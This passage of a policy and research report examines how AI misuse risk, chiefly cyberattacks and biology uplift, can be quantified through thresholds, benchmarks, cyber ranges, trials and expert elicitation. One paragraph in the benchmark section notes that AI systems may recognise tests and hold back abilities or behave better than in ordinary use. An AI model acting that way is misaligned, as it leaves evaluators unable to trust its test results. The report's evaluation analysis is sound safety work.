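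| Policy | Who gets the help | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, "High" | Not stated | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not stated | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Not stated | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
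| Amazon, 2025 | A moderately skilled attacker | Give material uplift in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their use |
| Microsoft, 2025, "High" | A low- to medium-skilled attacker | Give meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Magic, version 1.0 | A malicious expert | Cut the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |

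Meta started from outcomes instead. Its thresholds included the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The scams would probably fall outside the California definition, because the losses come from many small incidents.

The biological thresholds of the same period took a similar form. The test in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons. OpenAI's was whether a model gave novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. xAI defined a catastrophic event numerically, as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but for cyberattacks it relied on training its models to refuse.

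Few of these policies contain a figure that a tester could check. Magic's tenfold cost reduction is an exception. An early OpenAI draft also had such a figure, rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

### What "meaningful uplift" leaves open

Suppose that 1 in 100 untrained people can complete a difficult laboratory procedure without AI, and 3 in 100 can with it. AI triples the success rate but raises it by only two percentage points. If ten people a year attempt the procedure, AI adds one success every five years. If a thousand do, it adds twenty a year. A company could call any of these results meaningful or not, since its policy doesn't specify which quantity matters.

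The baseline is just as important. Jackson and colleagues find that most company policies compare a new model with existing AI systems, not with what people could do without AI. If each release raises attackers' success rate by 20 per cent over the last, no single increase may look meaningful, but after five releases the rate is two and a half times the original. A fixed baseline captures this total increase. OpenAI's 2025 biological threshold used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. SB 53 similarly lets a developer discount information a model reveals if people could find it elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind.

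Jackson and colleagues also criticise the policies for classing a model as safe just below a threshold and risky just above it. They add that the policies focus on spectacular new abilities, although AI might do more damage by improving ordinary attacks.

Thresholds can be more exact. Murray and colleagues cite work by Righetti (2025) and by Halstead and Righetti (2025) that starts from a hypothetical trial result, such as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The researchers then estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. With a threshold in this form, testers know what to measure and governments can see why the result matters, though estimating the risk of an epidemic from laboratory skill still requires judgement.

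### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit what an AI system can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and size of harm.

The case for capability thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can test a system's capabilities before release, repeat the test on the next version and let an outsider check the result. Risk estimates also depend on attackers and defences outside the developer's control, and two competent teams may produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

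The case for risk thresholds is that people care about harm, which test scores do not measure. A capability threshold also doesn't account for safeguards unless someone adds a separate rule for them, and nobody can compare a capability such as "automates whole attacks" with the risk from a chemical plant.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates become more reliable. Suppose a government will accept no more than $200 million a year in extra damage. Analysts estimate that an AI system able to solve medium-difficulty hacking tasks would add $90 million, and one able to solve hard tasks $260 million. The capability threshold is then set at the ability to solve hard tasks. If better backups reduce the estimate for hard tasks to $150 million, the threshold can be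 raised. If many more criminals gain access and the estimate for medium-difficulty tasks rises to $210 million, the threshold has to be lowered to that level.

This seems the best available compromise, but developers still have to make a difficult estimate of risk. They can make it in advance instead of before every release, and the capability threshold is only as reliable as that estimate.

Raman and colleagues (2025) recommended specific limits in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that thresholds should consider a range of threats and their effects and use an appropriate baseline. One of their proposals became the starting point for the probability model in the Berkeley white paper, which several of them co-wrote.

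### Expected loss and the chance of exceeding a limit

A risk threshold can limit the expected loss or the chance of a loss above some size, and the choice affects which systems pass. Suppose one AI system is certain to cause $10 million of damage next year, while another has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion and otherwise causes none. The expected damage is $10 million in both cases, so under a limit on expected loss either both systems pass or both fail. A limit that required the chance of a $1 billion loss to be below 1 per cent would exclude only the second. If the second system ran for thirty years at the same annual risk, the chance of at least one such loss would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

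A limit on the chance of a billion-dollar loss ignores how far the damage goes beyond a billion. A 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion would be treated the same as a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. A regulator could instead set several limits, such as a 1 per cent annual chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. It would probably also want a limit on expected loss, to catch damage from many smaller incidents.

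Murray and colleagues intend their models to support both kinds of claim, but their present simulation suits only limits on expected loss, because it leaves out random variation in losses from year to year. If every expert agreed that the second system had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, every run would return the average of $10 million, and the output would appear to show no chance of a billion-dollar loss. A second layer of random draws, to decide whether the disaster happens in a given year, would fix this. They list it as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the first version simple.

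### A network for judging phishing risk

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no threshold with a probability from a Bayesian network. Their sample threshold is crossed when an AI model's knowledge, tool use and accessibility change attackers' methods so much that defences cannot keep up, or that the threat shifts rapidly or dramatically. They admit that this wording is nearly as vague as the policies they criticise. The improvement is supposed to come from the next step, breaking the threshold into measurable variables.

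They try this out on phishing. Following a framework by Schmitt and Flechais (2024), they look for three effects of AI: more realistic messages and websites, better targeting and personalisation, and automation of the whole campaign. They add a fourth variable for the volume of attacks. Each variable has a few possible states, each with a probability.

The best evidence is on the quality of the messages. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote to them. Of the recipients, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for human experts, compared with 12 per cent for traditional phishing. In a 2023 study, Begou and colleagues had ChatGPT build a basic phishing page in an average of 29 seconds, though fewer than a third of attempts worked. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

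The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The count doesn't show how much of this fourfold rise is due to AI, and the rise began more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. However, older machine-learning filters have become less effective, and staff training will have to change because people can no longer recognise phishing by its bad spelling.

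Jackson and colleagues then sketch a network in which variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering jointly determine whether an employee opens a malicious email. Their diagram is illustrative, but invented figures show how such a network would work:

| | Today | Better AI | Better AI and better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that are convincing | 60% | 90% | 90% |
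| Convincing messages that pass the filter | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Convincing messages opened after passing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Crude messages that pass the filter | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Crude messages opened after passing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an employee opens a given message | 6.2% | about 9.1% | 1.4% |

The "today" result is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 for the convincing messages plus 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 for the crude ones. The attackers' AI is equally good in the middle and last columns, but the risk in the last column is lower than it is today. A capability threshold would trigger the same warning for both columns.

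Jackson and colleagues suggest filling in such a table by combining expert judgement with field data, treating an expert's opinion as a set of observations. Suppose an expert puts the opening rate at 30 per cent, and the analysts give that opinion the weight of 20 observations, equivalent to 6 openings in 20 messages. If a company then records 40 openings in 80 real messages, the combined estimate is 46 in 100. The expert's opinion counts for less as more data arrive.

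The final variable in a full network would describe the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". A government could then tie responses to the probabilities, for instance by requiring an audit if the chance of "intolerable" passed 1 per cent and a pause in deployment if it passed 5 per cent. Analysts could also run the network backwards to find the most likely cause of a breach, or vary one input at a time to see which defence reduces the risk most.

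Those percentages are also invented, because Jackson and colleagues do not propose any. They do not say how much change in attackers' methods would be intolerable, and they find no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. The phishing network also stops at an opened email, several steps before a stolen password, a locked network or a financial loss. The white paper shows that analysts can break a vague threshold into variables and find evidence for some of them, but not that the resulting probability would be accurate enough to justify stopping a release. Jackson and colleagues warn that there may not be enough data, and that security firms, whose reports supply much of it, have a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat.

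### From a society-wide limit to a limit for one scenario

Governments are likely to set limits for whole categories of harm. For example, a government might accept up to $1 billion a year in expected extra damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Modellers, however, estimate risk one scenario at a time. Murray and colleagues outline four steps for linking the two, but do not work through an example.

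1. **Relate the scenario to its category.** Analysts judge that ransomware attacks on hospitals account for 5 per cent of the expected damage in the category.
2. **Translate the limit.** The limit for this scenario is 5 per cent of $1 billion, or $50 million.
3. **Find the safeguards needed.** The risk model predicts $80 million of extra damage without safeguards, so they must prevent at least $30 million, or 37.5 per cent.
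4. **Measure the safeguards.** Tests suggest that they prevent half the damage. This leaves $40 million, which is within the limit.

The 5 per cent share is the least reliable number here. If the true share is 2 per cent, the limit falls to $20 million and the same system exceeds it. Analysts would probably estimate the share from past attacks, but AI may help some kinds of attack much more than others, which would change the shares. The safeguard figure is also uncertain. If half the criminals whom the safeguards block switch to another AI system, the safeguards prevent only a quarter of the damage, and the remaining $60 million is over the original limit.

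A limit on the chance of a large loss is harder to divide among scenarios. Three scenarios could each cause $400 million of damage in the same year, taking the total past $1 billion even though none came close alone. The modeller therefore has to add up the losses across scenarios before comparing the result with the limit.

Someone must also divide the limit among developers. If six companies each have a separate 1 per cent annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is nearly 6 per cent. The California and New York definitions apply to each developer's models separately and set no limit for the whole industry.

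### Who decides what is tolerable

Jackson and colleagues agree with the common objection that no model can determine how much risk a society should accept, calling this a "societal, not statistical, challenge". People cannot opt out of the risk that criminals will use AI against their hospital, as they can opt out of skiing. The harm would fall mostly on people outside the companies that control the technology, and public opinion may take years to change safety standards.

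This is a good argument against letting modellers set the limit, but not against having one. Somebody always decides how much risk to accept, and under the EU Code it is the developer. A parliament that set a maximum probability would be making the same decision in public, and modellers could then work on the factual question of whether a system meets that limit. Modellers would still make some value judgements, and these need political scrutiny too. Murray and colleagues, for example, measure cyber harm in dollars, so a death in a hospital attack affects their result only through its cost.

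Some risks may also be unsuitable for any trade-off. The workshop paper cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright instead of setting an acceptable probability of harm. Campaigners have called for similar "red lines" for AI. A ban avoids arguments over what probability is acceptable, but regulators still need a way to tell whether a system has crossed the line.

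Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to the public, and have used talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker limits than older safety-critical industries accept. They are especially concerned about military uses, and want military AI to meet the standards that already apply to defence systems.

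A comparison with aviation gives some support to their criticism. If "material" in the California definition meant a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, a single AI developer would be allowed about the same annual risk as the aviation limit allows across a fleet of a thousand aircraft in continuous flight. The statute doesn't rule out a higher figure.

The usual objection to applying the older limits to AI is that they depend on failure statistics that AI lacks. If regulators allowed at most one failure in a billion hours, no developer could prove compliance, and the rule would amount to a ban. A ban would be excessive for a chatbot that drafts letters, but the objection is much weaker for a system that selects military targets or controls a power station, because the buyer can choose not to use AI until somebody can show that it is safe enough.

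### Why enforcement needs upper bounds

To show that a system is within a risk limit, a developer needs an estimate high enough that the true risk is unlikely to exceed it. A lower bound is not enough, because the true risk could be above the limit even when the lower bound is below it.

In the earlier example, the limit is $200 million and the estimate is $120 million. If the experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the modelled scenarios cause more than $180 million in harm, and analysts add a quarter for omitted scenarios, the cautious estimate is $225 million and the system fails. Murray and colleagues suggest checking which parameter's uncertainty raises the upper estimate most, so that researchers can study it first. A good experiment might bring the cautious estimate below the limit without any change to the AI system.

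The EU Code requires something similar to this. Signatories must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after its assessment, tests that miss some of its capabilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and the added quarter in the example shows how much its size can matter.

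Historical records can put an upper bound on the probability of some rare events. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can plausibly have been. But thirty years without a given kind of attack gives only a loose bound. Assuming the annual chance stayed the same, a value of almost 10 per cent cannot be ruled out at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 years without an attack, and that record would still be a poor guide to the risk once attackers had a new tool.

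A developer might do better to find one step in the chain whose probability it can bound firmly. An attack cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, so if there is strong evidence that no more than one attempt in a thousand gets past a particular defence, each attempt's chance of success is at most one in a thousand, whatever the other estimates are. The bound holds only for attacks that have to pass that defence, so a developer who relies on it must show that attackers cannot bypass it. The developer must also bound the number of attempts and the damage each success could do.

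## Tests, trials and incident records: what data a model can use and how it can be checked

A firm bound on one step would need evidence from tests of AI systems, trials with people or records of real attacks.

### What a benchmark score measures

The nine cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* use two benchmarks as key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that analysts use to infer values in a risk model. Cybench is a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from four hacking competitions. In each, the AI system has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". The hardest took human teams nearly 25 hours, according to AI World. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people rewards for reporting. The AI system has to detect a flaw, exploit it or patch it.

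A high score on these tests shows that an AI system has a skill, but not how often the skill will lead to harm. A system that solves 60 per cent of the puzzles could not necessarily break into 60 per cent of company networks. Competition organisers make sure every puzzle has a solution, while a well-defended network may have no way in. The score also doesn't measure who the attackers would be, which victims they would choose or how much damage they would do. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that evaluators should tailor benchmarks to specific risk scenarios.

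BountyBench gets a little closer to measuring harm by giving each flaw a dollar value. In the published version of *BountyBench*, Zhang reports that the best AI agents of early 2025 detected 12.5 per cent of the flaws, exploited 67.5 per cent and patched 90 per cent. The detected flaws were worth $3,720 in rewards. But a reward is what a company paid to learn about a flaw, which may be far less than an attacker could have gained from it or a victim could have lost.

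Scores also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. An AI system that solves a puzzle one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The ten-try figure suits an attacker who can fail unnoticed, but if the first mistake sets off an alarm, the single-try figure is the relevant one. Published results differ in how they count attempts. Anthropic's recent Cybench scores are averages over single attempts, BountyBench allows up to three attempts, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a Cybench puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. These scores are not directly comparable, and the workshop participants complained that evaluators have no standard template for reporting them.

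### When a test reaches its ceiling

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, solved about 17 per cent of Cybench, according to AI World. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's later results, gives 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran, out of 40, on all ten tries, according to its system card, the technical document that a developer publishes about a new AI system. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the leading systems.

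Some of the last few percentage points came from better marking. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites a score of 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's system card. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gives the same model 100 per cent and warns that the figures may differ from earlier ones because it had found correct answers marked as wrong. A modeller who used the 93 per cent figure may have mistaken grading errors for a limit of the AI.

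Cybench can still separate weaker systems, so it is useful for tracking how far they lag behind the leaders. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores of 17 to 27 per cent for four of them, even with ten attempts at each puzzle. It is less clear whether BountyBench still separates the leading systems, because the scores above come from systems that are now far out of date. Even those systems left little room for improvement on the patching tasks, though they left plenty on the detection tasks.

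Once AI systems reach the maximum score on a test, the test is saturated, and every later system gets the same score. A risk model that relied on Cybench alone would therefore assign the same uplift to Mythos Preview and to any more capable system, so its estimate would stop rising while systems became more dangerous. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), is a systematic study of saturation in AI benchmarks.

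Saturated tests helped mislead some observers, who argued in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces this view partly to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, and partly to results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90 per cent interval for Mythos Preview ran from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

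The highest possible score on a test can also be well below 100 per cent. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, tests whether AI systems can use each of 898 real flaws to take control of software. Its creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow this, so a system that scored 65 per cent might have succeeded on every flaw where success was possible.

Newer tests still show differences between models. Anthropic reports in a later system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym and three other cyber tests, one of which uses old flaws in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic ran the Firefox test on Mythos Preview, it used 250 trials starting from 50 kinds of crash, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs. A large number of trials can therefore contain much less independent evidence than it seems to. When Anthropic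 removed those two bugs, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher. Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the bugs as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected easier ones.

AI systems may also recognise when they are being tested. Workshop participants listed this among their concerns, along with deliberate gaming of benchmarks. A system that recognises a test could hold back its abilities or behave better than it would in ordinary use. This makes failures harder to interpret than successes. If a system breaks into a simulated network, it has the skill to do so, unless the solution was in its training data. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have run out of computing budget, had poor tools or not tried. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, and weakest for loss of control, which depends on how the system behaves when nobody is testing it.

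### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI system has to carry out a whole attack. Single puzzles can be a misleading test of this ability because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. A system with a 96 per cent chance of completing each of 32 independent steps would complete all of them only about 27 per cent of the time.

The British government's AI Security Institute built a range of that length, called The Last Ones, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first complete solution. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level puzzles. No AI system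 could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same system had done better on The Last Ones and solved a second range, Cooling Tower. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. In December, two OpenAI systems solved it in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

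| Range | Date of report | AI system | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

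The testers did only a few runs, so the true success rates are uncertain. Three successes in ten runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a narrower interval, from about 74 to 100 per cent. The results for Mythos Preview also show that versions with the same product name can differ in ability, so a risk model should record which version the testers used.

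A risk model cannot use these rates directly as the chance that a real attack succeeds. In the first two ranges, the AI system started with access to the network, so the results leave out the step of getting in. These ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say for sure whether the system could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy was more secure, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that it too had no security team watching and that an error in the set-up gave the AI a head start. The institute had also disabled the safeguards that apply in the public version.

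A modeller could use the range results for the middle steps of an attack, and separately estimate the chances of entry, detection and getting past the safeguards. The results also give some evidence about the number of attempts. Thesis9 reports that the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, money would hardly limit how many networks a criminal group could try to attack.

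The institute is running short of hard tasks too. It estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It limits how much text an AI system can process on each task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a length. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more. The institute plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should make them harder and more realistic. Outsiders can run similar tests with *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines.

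### Trials with and without AI

An uplift trial directly measures how much AI helps people. In the standard design, researchers randomly split participants into two groups, give one group AI and the other only the internet, and set both the same task.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading AI systems of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off.

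Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If a risk model put the chance of success without AI at 6.6 per cent, this interval would be consistent with a chance of about 1.6 to 17 per cent with AI.

The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is poor evidence that AI made no difference.

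Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 stages Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It still suggests that those AI systems are unlikely to give novices a very large benefit.

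AI helped novices much more when they worked at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also scored higher than experts without AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not show that AI makes novices as capable as experts.

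Both trials used AI systems of the same generation, so better AI probably does not explain the gap between their results. Much of the gap may come from the difference between answering a question and doing the work by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because a video shows a technique that is hard to describe in words. A risk model should estimate uplift for planning and for practical work separately, because applying the fourfold figure to a laboratory step would greatly overstate the uplift found in the laboratory trial.

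Novices may also be bad at using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems working alone often did better than novices using them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, though people who used AI more heavily did not do better on the cell-growing task. A trial with untrained users may understate what a practised user could achieve, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also provided the laboratory and materials, so their trial did not test whether a malicious novice could obtain them.

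Earlier trials were much smaller. Anthropic's tests of whether its systems helped novices plan to acquire a biological weapon contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues say such studies have about 8 to 10 participants, so one unusually able person can change the result. Even the larger laboratory trial is dated, since it ended in August 2025 and the AI systems of late 2026 are much more capable.

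In cybersecurity, developers and evaluators run similar trials in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI system, according to Jackson and colleagues. The phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues came closer to measuring harm because it counted how many recipients clicked, but it did not measure how much AI would improve a particular criminal's results. AI systems can now complete simulated attacks alone, so measuring how well a novice works with AI may matter less than measuring whether the novice can hand the task over to it.

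### Records of real incidents

Tests and trials cannot show how many people attempt an attack, so modellers need records of real incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, by Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, classifies more than 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and type of harm. The tracker is useful for finding scenarios that nobody had thought to model, but much less useful for measuring how often incidents happen, because a rise in entries could mean more harm, more use of AI or more press interest.

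Developers' threat reports describe criminals and state-backed groups whom a company has caught misusing its AI systems. They can contain detail that public databases lack, since the developer can see what the attacker asked for. But a developer sees only activity on its own systems, so it cannot see what criminals do with AI systems they download and run themselves. It may also never learn whether an attack worked or how much it harmed the victim. The workshop participants also worried that developers highlight their successes and leave out their failures. Readers cannot work out from a report on the groups a company stopped how many others it missed.

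Rodriguez and colleagues used records of more than 12,000 incidents to find the bottleneck steps in attacks that take the most resources. This avoids some of the problems with counting incidents, since an incomplete record can still show which steps attacks involve. Separate tests are needed to measure how often AI actually reduced the resources those steps take.

Selective reporting can badly distort a risk model, even if the record captures most of the damage. In a hypothetical case, victims might report 10 per cent of small attacks and 90 per cent of large ones.

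| | Small attacks ($10,000 each) | Large attacks ($1 million each) | Total damage | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 900 | 100 | $109 million | $109,000 |
| What victims reported | 90 | 90 | $90.9 million | $505,000 |

The reported total is only 17 per cent too low, because the large attacks account for most of the damage. But suppose an analyst takes the average damage from these reports and the correct number of attacks, 1,000, from a survey. Multiplying them gives $505 million, more than four times the true total. Modellers often have to combine sources in this way, so they need to know what each one leaves out.

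Attributing an incident to AI is harder still. According to Jackson and colleagues, public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped to find a flaw, even when other sources confirm that it did. Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview shows how ambiguous the evidence can be. The number of serious flaws recorded by the 21 organisations it examined was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, and earlier AI systems might have found many of the same ones with that funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software on which people had already used AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

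The spread of AI also makes it harder to measure a baseline success rate for attacks without AI. Suppose attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time without AI and 8 per cent with it, but attackers used AI in 40 per cent of the cases that analysts labelled as AI-free. The measured baseline is then 6.2 per cent, and the estimated uplift is 1.8 percentage points instead of 3. Records from before attackers had AI avoid this problem, but they reflect the defences of that time.

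Jackson and colleagues suggest that trials with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate uplift. Even in a trial, preventing the group without AI from using it takes effort. Hong and colleagues gave participants study laptops and blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the group without AI still reported using it occasionally, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

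### Checking a model of an event that has not happened

A model of an AI-enabled catastrophe that has never occurred cannot be checked against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the model would defeat its purpose, and years without one may provide little evidence. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent under the first model and 99 per cent under the second, so ten such years would hardly help to choose between them, although their estimates differ tenfold. Those years would be even less informative if governments had tightened safeguards because of the first model.

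The workshop participants did not resolve this problem, but they identified several partial checks.

Backtesting means giving a model only the information available before some past year and comparing its output with what happened. For common crimes such as ransomware, this can expose a baseline that is far too high or too low. But it requires reliable loss figures, and the participants noted that sources vary widely on damage. If estimates of a year's losses range from $100 million to $400 million, almost any forecast in that range will look acceptable. Modellers also know what happened and may adjust their assumptions to fit it, perhaps without noticing. Success with ordinary ransomware would only weakly support a model of an attack on a national power grid.

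A forecast published in advance avoids hindsight bias. The nine cyber models of 2025 include estimates of the risk once AI can reliably complete every task in Cybench and BountyBench. AI has since reached that point on Cybench, so analysts could start to compare these estimates with actual losses. However, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners, so if losses did not rise in the following months, that might only mean that criminals could not get the best systems.

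Sensitivity analysis tests how much the result changes when an analyst varies one input. In the earlier example of a four-step attack, the expected damage with AI was about $242 million. If the chance of step 3 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, the expected damage ranges from $227 million to $257 million. If the number of attackers could be anywhere from 60 to 240, it ranges from $121 million to $484 million. Better data on the number of attackers would therefore be more useful than better data on step 3. But the method only covers inputs already in the model and ranges the analyst considers plausible, so it cannot reveal a missing scenario or a wrongly drawn link between steps.

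Analysts can also check whether inputs keep the same ranking by importance when different experts supply the numbers. One way to rank them is with Shapley values, which divide a total among several causes by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could be introduced. In the same example, AI raised the damage by $122 million. The extra attackers add $24 million if they are counted first and about $40 million if they are counted after the easier steps, an average of $32 million. The easier steps account for the remaining $90 million. If a second group of experts disagreed about the total but the easier steps still mattered most, that would be some reason to concentrate defences on those steps. Jackson and colleagues regard a stable ranking as a sign of internal coherence, not of accuracy. Experts who share a false belief will produce a stable ranking that is wrong.

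The most direct way to check a model against reality is to compare one of its steps with a trial. For example, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted the results of the laboratory trial. They expected 12 per cent of the group without AI and 27 per cent of the group with it to complete the core tasks, which would have been about 9 and 21 people. Only 5 people without AI and 4 with it did so. A risk model that used the forecasts for this step would have greatly overstated how often novices with AI succeed. The trial was less decisive about uplift, because its wide confidence interval still includes the 2.25-fold increase in the success rate that the forecasts implied.

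A trial can therefore correct a number for one step, one group of people and one generation of AI, but it cannot check how many people would attempt a real attack, how the steps depend on one another or how much harm would follow. Jackson and colleagues advise comparing a trial's results with the model's estimates before adding them to the model, because data used to set a number cannot serve as an independent test of it.

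## Structured elicitation: nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

Trials cover very few of the steps in a risk model, so modellers get most of their numbers by asking people. Expert elicitation is a formal way to do this, in which experts give numerical estimates, state how uncertain they are and explain their reasoning. The most developed example for AI is the set of nine cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which the research organisation SaferAI and outside specialists published in December 2025.

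SaferAI had tried the approach on a small scale that March. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how likely criminals would be to develop working malware with AI systems at five levels of ability, taking the chance without AI to be 25 per cent. That pilot covered a single step, while the December models cover whole attacks, from the number of criminals to the damage they do.

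### Six steps and nine scenarios

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a small set of attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the baseline value of every factor.
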